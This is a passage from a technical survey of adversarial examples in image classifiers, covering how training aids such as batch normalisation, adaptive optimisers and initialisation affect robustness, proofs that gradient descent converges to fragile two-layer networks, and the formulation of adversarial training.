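$$\exp\!\left(-\max_i \big(u_i (x_i - w_i)\big)^2\right),$$

where $w$ is the stored point and $u_i$ sets how much input $i$ matters. Only the input with the largest scaled difference affects the output, so small changes to many inputs do not add up as they do in a dot product.

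These units are hard to train because the exponential is flat far from the stored point and the maximum sends a gradient to only one input. De Alfaro kept the units unchanged but replaced their derivatives during training, using $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$ instead of $-e^{-z}$ as the derivative of $e^{-z}$. At $z = 25$, this increases the derivative's magnitude from $10^{-11}$ to 0.2. A similar change let the maximum pass some gradient to every input close to the largest.

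The largest network levelled off at 86.4% accuracy on MNIST when trained with true gradients, but the same network reached 96.8% with false ones. A good solution therefore existed that ordinary gradient descent had failed to find. This is the best evidence for the view that better optimisation could weaken the trade-off. But ordinary RBF units, which use Euclidean distance, were harder to train even with false gradients, especially in deep networks, as the failures of 2014 would suggest.

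The evidence on robustness is weaker. A similar network classified 93.3% of test digits correctly under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. A ReLU network kept 67.4% accuracy under the same attack, but only 2.0% under the single-step fast gradient sign method with the same limit. Projected gradient descent therefore missed many of the ReLU network's errors, and it may have missed many in the other network too. De Alfaro acknowledged that the gradient near valid inputs gives limited information about where adversarial examples lie. Flat units can hinder an attack for the same reason that they hinder training, so there may be errors that the attack failed to find.

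In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) changed the loss instead of the derivatives, proposing a family of losses for deep RBF networks that they said avoids vanishing gradients. They also let the network reject inputs. They too reported high accuracy and resistance to attack on MNIST, whose digits are much easier to classify than photographs.

### Nonlinear in the input, linear in the weights

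A network does not have to be nearly linear in its input to be easy to train. A kernel machine computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training examples and $K$ measures similarity. With a Gaussian $K$, this is an RBF network with one unit for each training example. The stored points never move, and training sets only the weights $\alpha_i$. Since the output is linear in these weights, the usual losses are convex, meaning that they have no poor local minimum in which gradient descent could get stuck.

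*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel machines with neural networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, attacks could change each pixel by up to 40/255. A Gaussian kernel machine trained with the cross-entropy loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while a small convolutional network trained on perturbed images kept 28.0%. Attacks that don't use exact gradients gave no sign that flatness was hiding the ordinary kernel machines' errors from gradient-based attacks.

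The Gaussian shape cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of kernel machine kept only 12.5% with a squared-error loss. Part of that gap may come from kernel width, because Yadav and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and found that narrower kernels were more robust. The cross-entropy version had lower accuracy on clean images than almost every other model.

The kernel machines' advantage was smaller on photographs. They beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points on four of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines against Euclidean attacks and better against maximum-norm attacks.

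A basic kernel machine does not learn features, because its measure of similarity is fixed in advance. Yadav and colleagues also tested a version that repeatedly adjusts this measure to the directions in which the model's output changes most. On the house numbers of SVHN, this raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and produced the most robust model in the comparison. But in a test that varied the number of adjustments, more of them made the model less robust. So convex training of a strongly nonlinear model is possible, but it avoids the task at which the deep RBF networks failed, which was learning features through many layers of units whose output fades with distance.

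### Batch normalisation

If ease of training itself reduces stability, other aids to training should reduce it too, even when the network's units stay the same. Batch normalisation is a good test of this. During training, it takes each unit's sum, subtracts the average over the current batch of examples, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Networks usually train faster with it and work with a wider range of settings.

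Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained matched networks with and without batch normalization, then attacked them with repeated gradient steps under a maximum-norm limit on the change to the input.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy without → with | Accuracy under attack without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer convolutional network, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
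| Eight-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% → 97.9% | 66.7% → 22.9% |

The "without" version of the residual network still had one normalisation layer. The MNIST result is the most striking, because a single normalisation layer left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy under attack by 44 percentage points. Random noise also harmed the normalised networks more in all four comparisons, though not consistently on ImageNet.

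Later work reports similar trade-offs. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that removing batch normalisation made networks more robust but lowered their test accuracy and hindered optimisation. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), normalised networks often stayed accurate under weak noise but failed more abruptly than unnormalised networks as the noise grew.

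Researchers agree less about the cause. Galloway and colleagues pointed to a proof that stacking many normalised layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, but this growth cannot explain the damage from a single normalised layer.

Batch normalisation may also make networks more vulnerable to attack because it stores averages during training and uses them afterwards. Attacked images shift the true averages, so the stored ones no longer fit. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that the extra vulnerability disappeared when the network used averages from the test batch instead. If this explanation is right, the vulnerability comes from using stored averages rather than from easier training.

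This explanation does not cover a result in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020). The paper also tested layer, group and instance normalisation, which work on each image separately and need no stored averages. Under a Euclidean attack, a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 had 34.0% accuracy without normalisation, 28.6% with batch normalisation, 28.9% with layer, 26.7% with group and 13.4% with instance normalisation.

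Benz and colleagues proposed that normalisation helps networks learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which only such patterns match the labels. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while one with it started to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

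They then built images in which the robust features indicated one class and the non-robust features another. The normalised network's predictions first followed the robust features, with agreement peaking at about 80%, and later switched mostly to the non-robust ones. Without normalisation, the network's predictions followed the robust features throughout.

In this account, easier training causes the loss of stability because brittle patterns are among the things that become easier to learn, not because the networks are nearly linear. Benz and colleagues compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, and found that the two were less similar in networks with normalisation. The normalised networks were therefore less linear near the data as well as less stable. From the 2014 argument, one would expect less stable networks to be more linear.

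Other aids to training had no such effect. Removing the residual connections from a 56-layer network changed the similarity of the gradients a lot early in training but hardly at all by the end. Fixup, a way of choosing starting weights that lets deep residual networks train without batch normalisation, gave about the same clean accuracy and a higher similarity. Benz and colleagues concluded that more stable training need not make a network's features less robust. However, this similarity is only a stand-in for robustness. The residual networks that Galloway and colleagues tested were much less robust than their plain ones, and they recommended testing residual connections separately.

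### Adam and SGD

Changing the optimiser does not change the network itself. Plain SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. This often speeds up training considerably.

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared the three methods on seven datasets. The networks had similar accuracy on clean data, but those trained with SGD were more accurate under random noise and under Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks.

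They traced the difference to parts of an image, mostly fine detail, that carry little information about its class. Removing more than half of each training image's frequency components barely changed test accuracy. Coarse noise patterns hurt all the networks about equally, while finer ones did more harm to the networks trained with adaptive methods.

A model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the first input is always three times the second, so every example has the form $(3t, t)$, and the correct output is $10t$. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $(3, 1)$ and stops at $(3, 1)$. A simplified version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient moves both weights equally and stops at $(2.5, 2.5)$. Both models are right on every example. Adding $(1, -3)$ to the input, a change that never occurs in the data, does not affect the output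 of the model trained with gradient descent but lowers the output of the one trained with simplified Adam by 5.

Ma and colleagues proved that, among linear models that fit such data perfectly, the expected loss under a Euclidean attack of size $\epsilon$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$. This loss is 25% higher for the second model, whose weights have a squared norm of 12.5 instead of 10. In deep networks, they found that adaptive methods often led to larger Lipschitz constants, which allow the output to change faster as the input changes. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that, on a problem Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017, the SGD solution is more robust than the adaptive one under both kinds of attack.

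So the cause in these models is the direction of the steps rather than their speed, since the sign method would reach the same weights however slowly it ran. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) supports this reading. It proves that, when a linear classifier can separate the classes, Adam in its idealised form finds the widest margin for a given size of largest weight, while gradient descent finds the widest margin for a given Euclidean norm. In experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, *Flavors of Margin* (2024) found that Adam with its usual settings behaved much like the sign method for a while after fitting the training data.

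Adaptive methods do not always give the more fragile solution. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks on data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only one of the two informative inputs, whereas Adam used both and learned a bent boundary closer to the best one.

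They also trained networks on MNIST digits with a coloured patch that revealed the class. Adam produced a more nonlinear boundary, larger margins overall, and higher accuracy when the link between colour and class was reversed at test time. This accuracy result does not contradict the results of Ma and colleagues on small perturbations, because reversing the colour is a large change to a visible feature. The experiment shows that an optimiser that speeds up training can also produce a more nonlinear model, contrary to a simple reading of the trade-off.

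### Width, depth and starting weights

Weight initialisation is the clearest case of an aid to training that seems to reduce stability, though part of the reduction is only apparent. In a ReLU network, about half the units are off at the start, which halves the average squared signal at each layer. LeCun initialisation, an older scheme, does not correct for this. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to compensate, so signals and gradients keep their size in deep networks.

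*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives upper bounds on how much a small random change to the input alters a network's output. The bounds for deep networks assume lazy training, in which the weights hardly change during training. With LeCun initialisation, each extra layer multiplies the bound by 0.71, so twenty more layers reduce it about a thousandfold. With He initialisation, the bound grows with depth.

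The LeCun network responds far less to the change, but its logits are smaller too. Without biases, a ReLU network with LeCun weights computes the same logits as one with the corresponding He weights, scaled down by a constant factor. At the start of training, the two networks therefore pick the same class for every input, and the same perturbations change their answers. The LeCun network is less confident and has smaller gradients, but its decisions are no more robust.

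Zhu and colleagues found that the stability bound first gets worse as layers widen, then improves once the network has many more weights than training examples. Wide networks are generally easier to fit, so this is evidence against a simple trade-off between ease of optimisation and stability. However, the bounds concern random changes averaged over the data, and a network that is stable in that sense can still fail when the change is chosen deliberately.

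Experiments with trained networks show no consistent effect of size. Benz and colleagues found that input gradients at nearby points were slightly more similar in wider networks and slightly less similar in deeper ones. Galloway and colleagues tested convolutional networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under attack fell from 55.6% with eight layers to 40.3% with thirteen. The deeper network was also harder to train, since one of ten attempts failed, and even deeper networks did not train at all. In their fully connected networks on MNIST, also without normalisation, robustness rose with depth, although very deep networks were again hard to train.

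## What is proved about gradient descent and unstable solutions

When a trained network is unstable, experiments rarely show whether a stable network with the same accuracy exists. For some simple networks, mathematicians have proved that such a network exists and that gradient descent does not find it. The main proofs about trained networks concern networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They measure attacks by the Euclidean norm, so "length" here means Euclidean length.

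### Training that barely moves the weights

Theorists can prove that gradient descent reaches a low training loss in a setting called lazy training, where the weights stay very close to their random starting values. A very wide network can fit its data this way because many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large enough change in the output. Since the weights move so little, the output is almost a linear function of them. This makes the loss nearly convex, which is why the proof works.

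Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} a_s \max(0,\, w_s^\top x),$$

whose sign gives the predicted class. Each $a_s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and never changes. The components of each $w_s$ start as independent normal values with variance 1. The lazy regime consists of all networks in which no $w_s$ lies further than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its starting point, for some constant $C_0$.

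For an input of length 1, the network's output $f$ stays small throughout this regime. At the start, each $w_s^\top x$ typically has size about 1. The random signs make the $m$ terms mostly cancel, so their sum typically has size about $\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ leaves a number of order 1. Training changes each unit's output by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, so it changes $f$ by at most $C_0$.

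The input gradient is much larger:

$$\nabla_x f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s\,\text{on}} a_s w_s .$$

Each $w_s$ has $d$ components of typical size 1, so its length is about $\sqrt d$. About half the units are on, and adding $m/2$ vectors of this length in unrelated directions gives a vector of length about $\sqrt{md/2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives $\sqrt{d/2}$. Training barely changes this length, because it moves each $w_s$ only slightly and switches only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units on or off.

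If the output is of order 1 and the slope is of order $\sqrt d$, a step of order $1/\sqrt d$ is enough to change the output's sign, as long as the slope stays roughly constant over the step. If $f(x) = 1$ and the input is an MNIST image scaled to length 1 ($d = 784$), the slope is about 20 and the necessary step is about 0.05, or 5% of the input's length. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 inputs, the necessary step is about 0.4% of the input's length.

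Wang and colleagues proved that for any given input of length 1, with high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step on the input only slightly longer than $1/\sqrt d$ flips the prediction of every network in the lazy regime. Attacks of this size therefore succeed on at least 90% of test inputs, whatever the data.

The result covers every network in the regime, so it holds however training picks the weights. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss, cannot find a robust network there because none exists. Wang and colleagues pointed out that Gao and colleagues had assumed such a network exists in their 2019 convergence proof for adversarial training.

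The proof that the slope stays constant requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until the input has about three million numbers, so the theorem may not cover ordinary images, though experiments suggest that its conclusion holds for them. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 units to tell MNIST zeros from ones, using images reduced to between 25 and 784 pixels. The shortest successful gradient step shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

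They also ran adversarial training on the same digits, moving the weights back into the allowed range after every step. With 1,000 units, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the attack was longer than about $5/\sqrt d$. In another test, they fixed the attack's length at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Once each $w_s$ could move slightly further than $25/\sqrt m$, adversarial training produced networks that projected gradient descent could not fool. So the restriction on the weights caused the failure, at least on this very easy task.

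### Networks that have learned nothing

The steep slope in this proof comes almost entirely from the random starting weights rather than from what the network learned. Wang and colleagues built on earlier results about untrained networks. Daniely and Shacham showed in 2020 that small perturbations flip the output of random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower, and later papers removed the restrictions on width. Daniely (2025) extended these results to convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*. A change of about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length is again enough to flip the output.

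For a fully connected network of sigmoid-like units with $f(-x) = -f(x)$, the proof uses almost no other details of the network. Inputs of a given length form a sphere, and the output is positive on one half of it and negative on the other. When the input dimension $d$ is large, nearly every point on a sphere of radius $r$ lies within about $r/\sqrt d$ of any given region that covers half the sphere. Random weights make any given input equivalent to a random point on the sphere, so an input whose output has the opposite sign is almost certainly nearby. Untrained networks are therefore vulnerable even without nearly linear units.

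In lazy training, optimisation is provably easy and the solutions are provably unstable, so it is the closest thing to a proof of the 2014 trade-off between ease of optimisation and local stability. But the nearly convex loss cannot be the only cause of the instability, because some of Yadav and colleagues' kernel machines had a convex loss and still resisted attacks well.

### Margins in the space of weights

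Outside the lazy regime, the weights can move far from their starting values, and stability depends on where they end up. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied this for gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their network has the form

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\, w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

and training adjusts all the weights and biases, written together as one long vector $\theta$. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the loss on example $i$ is $\log(1 + e^{-y_i N(x_i)})$, so it depends on the score $y_i N(x_i)$, which is positive when the prediction is right.

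Multiplying $\theta$ by a number $\alpha > 0$ multiplies every score by $\alpha^2$. Once all the scores are positive, scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss, so the weights grow forever. The predictions depend only on the direction of $\theta$. Many directions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient flow tends towards particular ones, a tendency called its implicit bias.

Lyu and Li in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020 had worked out which directions these are. If gradient flow ever classifies all the training examples correctly with a low enough loss, the direction of $\theta$ approaches a stationary point of the problem

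$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

The goal is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. Equivalently, we can fix the size of $\theta$ and maximise the lowest score, which is the margin.

A stationary point is one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. It must meet all the constraints, and there must be numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

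$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta N(x_i),$$

with $\lambda_i = 0$ for every example whose score is above 1. A KKT point need not have the largest margin, even compared with nearby solutions.

### A robust network that fits the data

Suppose every input has length $\sqrt d$ and no two inputs have an inner product larger in size than $c\,d$, for some $c < 1$. Vardi and colleagues constructed a robust network with one hidden unit for each example:

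$$v_j = y_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{2x_j}{(1-c)\,d}, \qquad b_j = -\frac{1+c}{1-c}.$$

On example $x_j$, the weighted sum, including the bias, is exactly 1 at unit $j$ and at most $-1$ at every other unit. Only unit $j$ is on, so the score is 1. A change to the input shorter than $\tfrac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$ cannot switch unit $j$ off or any other unit on.

To show why a large margin does not make a network robust, they used $d$ examples at right angles to one another, half in each class. The robust network has $w_j = 2x_j/d$ and $b_j = -1$. Halving the weights and removing the biases gives a second network with the same score of 1 on every example. In this second network, each example lies exactly at the threshold where all the other units switch on. A small change to an example can therefore turn on every unit of the opposite class at once, and their small outputs add up as in the dot-product argument.

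An even smaller network has one unit per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's examples divided by $d$. It too gives every example a score of 1. With $d = 10{,}000$, so that each input has length 100, the three networks compare as follows:

| Network | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights and biases | Change that flips a training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with biases | 10,000 | 20,004 | at least 50 |
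| One unit per example, no biases | 10,000 | 200 | about 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no biases | 2 | 2.8 | about 1 |

Multiplying $v_j$ by a positive number and dividing $w_j$ and $b_j$ by it leaves a unit's output unchanged, so the table uses the scaling that makes each sum smallest. The least robust of the three networks has the smallest sum, and therefore the largest margin.

For a linear classifier without a bias, the distance from an input to the boundary is the input's score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the largest margin also gives the greatest distance. This no longer follows when the network has hidden units with biases. In the robust network, the biases keep each unit off for other examples without making the output steeper, but they count towards the size of $\theta$ like any other weight. The network's total would be only 400 with the same weights and no biases.

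### Why gradient flow misses it

This comparison alone does not show that gradient flow reaches a fragile network, because it may stop at a KKT point whose margin is not the largest. Vardi and colleagues therefore proved that every KKT point is fragile under certain conditions. Each class must make up at least a fixed share of the examples. If $p$ is the largest inner product in size between two examples, the number of examples $n$ must also satisfy

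$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

A single perturbation $z = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, with a length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, then flips the network's classification of every training example. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example gives an output of $-1$ or lower, and adding it to any negative example gives an output of 1 or higher.

The proof begins by showing that every example has a score of exactly 1. It then applies the KKT conditions to the hidden weights:

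$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is on for example $i$ and 0 if it is off. A unit with positive $v_j$ is therefore a weighted sum of positive examples minus a weighted sum of negative ones. Since the examples are nearly at right angles, subtracting $z$ lowers the weighted sum in every such unit and raises it in every unit with negative $v_j$.

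Raising a unit's weighted sum has no effect while the unit is off, and the units with negative $v_j$ may all be off at a positive example. But the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their sums can be, so the first part of the perturbation brings them all to zero or above. Any further increase in these sums lowers the output. These units have to produce the output of $-1$ at the negative examples, so their response cannot be too weak. A short second part of the perturbation is therefore enough to take the output from $1$ to $-1$.

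The perturbation gets shorter as the number of examples $n$ grows, up to the permitted limit. If the examples are at right angles to each other and $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, the perturbation's length stays constant while the inputs' length grows like $\sqrt d$. For random inputs, the limit on $n$ is roughly $\sqrt d$, and at that limit the perturbation's length grows like $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

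Since $z$ depends only on the training data, it is an effective attack on every network that gradient flow can approach, whatever the network's width or starting weights. Attacks therefore provably transfer between networks in this setting. This also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer, since $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is the weight vector of a very simple linear classifier.

The conditions exclude most real data. Photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1 have large inner products, and data sets such as CIFAR-10 have far more images than inputs per image. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, and only their behaviour on training examples in the limit of endless training. A second version applies the conditions only to the examples with the lowest score, but it is hard to know in advance which these will be.

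Vardi and colleagues tested larger data sets of random inputs with random labels, varying $d$ from 100 to 1,000 and using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. One perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped the classification of every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest. These examples made up at least 92% of each data set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They conjectured that the limit on the number of examples can be relaxed significantly.

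### Clusters and averaged features

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two of these limits by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one class. Only the cluster centres have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can be much larger than $d$, and the result covers new examples. They proved that every KKT point classifies new examples accurately, but that a single perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips nearly all of those predictions, even though some networks withstand perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

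In this setting, the trained networks are vulnerable even without harmful overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin had suspected was the cause of vulnerability in deep networks. The gap between the trained networks and the robust ones grows with the number of clusters, so the theorem establishes only a small gap when there are few clusters.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identifies the network that ordinary gradient descent finds in a finite number of steps, starting from very small weights and with the output weights fixed. Every hidden unit ends up pointing along the average of its class's cluster centres, so the network is in effect the one with one unit per class. Attacks that fool it are about $\sqrt k$ times shorter than those a robust network withstands. The proof requires the input dimension $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which could mean ten billion dimensions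 for ten clusters. But the units averaged the centres in the same way in an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

Li and colleagues obtained a different outcome by changing the labels. They trained a network to predict the cluster of each example, then added up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. They proved that gradient descent then learns the cluster centres separately, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands attacks of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant. Cluster labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, because Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that predicts the clusters correctly. Gradient descent does not learn that network, so its implicit bias helps robustness in this case.

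In experiments that grouped the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 into two, networks trained on the original ten labels were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained on two labels. But finer labels cannot be a complete remedy, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and are still easy to fool.

### Units that keep the clusters apart

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the units instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU computes

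$$\frac{\max(0,\, w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $w$. At 60 degrees, for example, $p = 3$ cuts the output to a quarter of the ReLU's.

This stops small changes from adding up. Suppose the opposite class has 100 clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, with one unit per cluster. An attack of length 0.5 spread evenly over these centres gives each unit a weighted sum of 0.05. With ordinary ReLUs and no biases, the 100 outputs add up to 5, far more than the correct class's score of about 1. With $p = 3$, they add up to $100 \times 0.05^3 = 0.0125$.

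Min and Vidal compared two explicit classifiers on $K$ tight clusters of this kind. The one with averaged ReLU units fails under attacks slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. The one with a polynomial unit for each cluster withstands attacks of length almost 0.71 for any number of clusters.

In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow finds these two classifiers. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for the ReLU classifier in a slightly different setting. For the polynomial classifier, Min and Vidal had a partial result about early training, when the weights are still very small. In this phase, an ordinary ReLU unit pointing almost along the average of its class's centres stays near that direction. With $p \ge 3$, units at a small angle to the average move away from it, while units close to a single centre stay close.

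A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) gave the full proof in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They showed that gradient flow on a two-layer polynomial ReLU network finds a classifier with the best possible robustness to Euclidean attacks. The data come from round Gaussian clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and the training uses no perturbed examples.

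These units are more nonlinear than ReLUs, but gradient flow can still train them, unlike the quadratic units of 2014. They too become hard to train when $p$ is very large, because a unit's output and gradient then vanish unless the input points almost exactly along its weights, much as in a narrow RBF unit.

Min and Vidal also trained networks with 500 hidden units to distinguish even MNIST digits from odd ones. As $p$ increased, the networks became more robust to maximum-norm attacks, and those with $p > 1$ had slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ReLU network. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain why robustness improved.

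### How slowly the distance grows

Proofs about the limit of endless training don't show how long a real training run would take to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, answered this question for an extremely small network. The input is a single number, the two training points are $-1$ and $1$, and the output is $\max(0, w_1x+b_1) - \max(0, w_2x+b_2)$. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points, and gradient descent approaches it.

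After enough steps, the boundary lies at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps $t$, because the steps shrink exponentially as the scores rise. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that for almost all starting weights with a low enough loss, the boundary's distance from its best position shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

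In their simulations, the numerator settled at 1 or more in about 10% of the runs that learned to classify both points. With a numerator of 1 and their step size of 0.05, the update rules imply that the boundary takes about $10^5$ steps to come within 0.1 of its best position, and around $10^{44}$ steps to come within 0.01.

This slowness matters only if one needs almost the best possible distance, since 0.9 is nearly as good as 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved that, for a standard choice of random starting weights, there is some fixed probability that the shortfall from the best distance is at least $1/(25 + 5\ln(1+4\eta t))$ from step $7/\eta$ on, where $\eta$ is the step size. This lower bound is about 0.024 at first and then falls. They argued, without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to improve faster, because such networks can contain pairs of units like these. Modified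 algorithms reach the best margin much faster in linear models, but it is unclear whether they would keep the same implicit bias in networks.

### Theorems and conjectures

Two versions of the trade-off have been proved for two-layer ReLU networks. The first shows that every lazily trained network is unstable, within the widths it allows. The second shows that, for certain data with many nearly perpendicular examples or clusters, every network that gradient flow can approach is much less stable than some other network that fits the same data.

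The second result implies that a more exact version of the same optimisation procedure cannot make models stable in these settings, because running gradient flow for longer brings the weights closer to a fragile solution. Finer labels and different units did improve stability, even though training still used gradient descent or gradient flow. These cases are also counterexamples to the broadest version of the trade-off, that any model which is easy to train must be unstable.

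The trade-off remains a conjecture for deep networks trained on photographs. Vardi and colleagues believe that implicit bias causes adversarial examples in these networks too, but no theorem yet covers such networks or data.

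## Training on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training does not reward correct answers on inputs near the training examples. Adversarial training perturbs each example within a set limit to raise the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed copy. Szegedy and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2013, but the approach became practical only a year later with the fast gradient sign method, which requires much less computation.

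### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the perturbation, which may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. Each training step begins with the maximum. With the weights fixed, the algorithm starts from a random point within the limit around each image and runs several steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss. It then computes the gradient for the weights at the perturbed images and takes an ordinary descent step. The search starts again each time an image comes up, because different perturbations raise the loss most under the new weights.

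The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. At a maximum, small allowed shifts in the perturbation hardly affect the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. ReLU networks are not smooth and the search is approximate, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

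A low worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. In practice, the search for the worst perturbation gives only a lower bound on this loss, so a weak search can make a fragile network seem robust.

### The exact answer for logistic regression

For a linear model, the inner maximum has a formula. Let the labels be $y = \pm 1$, so that the loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$. The worst perturbation moves every input by $\epsilon$ against the correct class, which lowers the score $y(w^\top x + b)$ by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. That sum is the L1 norm of the weights, written $\|w\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

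$$\log\!\Big(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1}\Big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this in 2014, but their printed formula has the right sign only for positive examples. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the version that works for both labels.

The result resembles L1 weight decay, which keeps weights small by adding $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss, but here the norm is inside the logarithm. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack. The norm then pulls each nonzero weight toward zero with strength $q\,\epsilon$, whereas weight decay pulls with constant strength $\lambda$. When an example's score under attack is 0, $q$ is 0.5, and when the score is 8, $q$ is only 0.0003. Adversarial training therefore almost stops shrinking the weights once the model classifies attacked examples correctly by a wide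 margin. If the model can't fit the data well to begin with, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

Weight decay is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it assumes an attacker could shift each class's score independently. A single perturbation usually cannot align with all the weight vectors. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network on MNIST, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the $\epsilon$ that worked well in adversarial training, left the network stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its test accuracy.

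### The 2014 experiment

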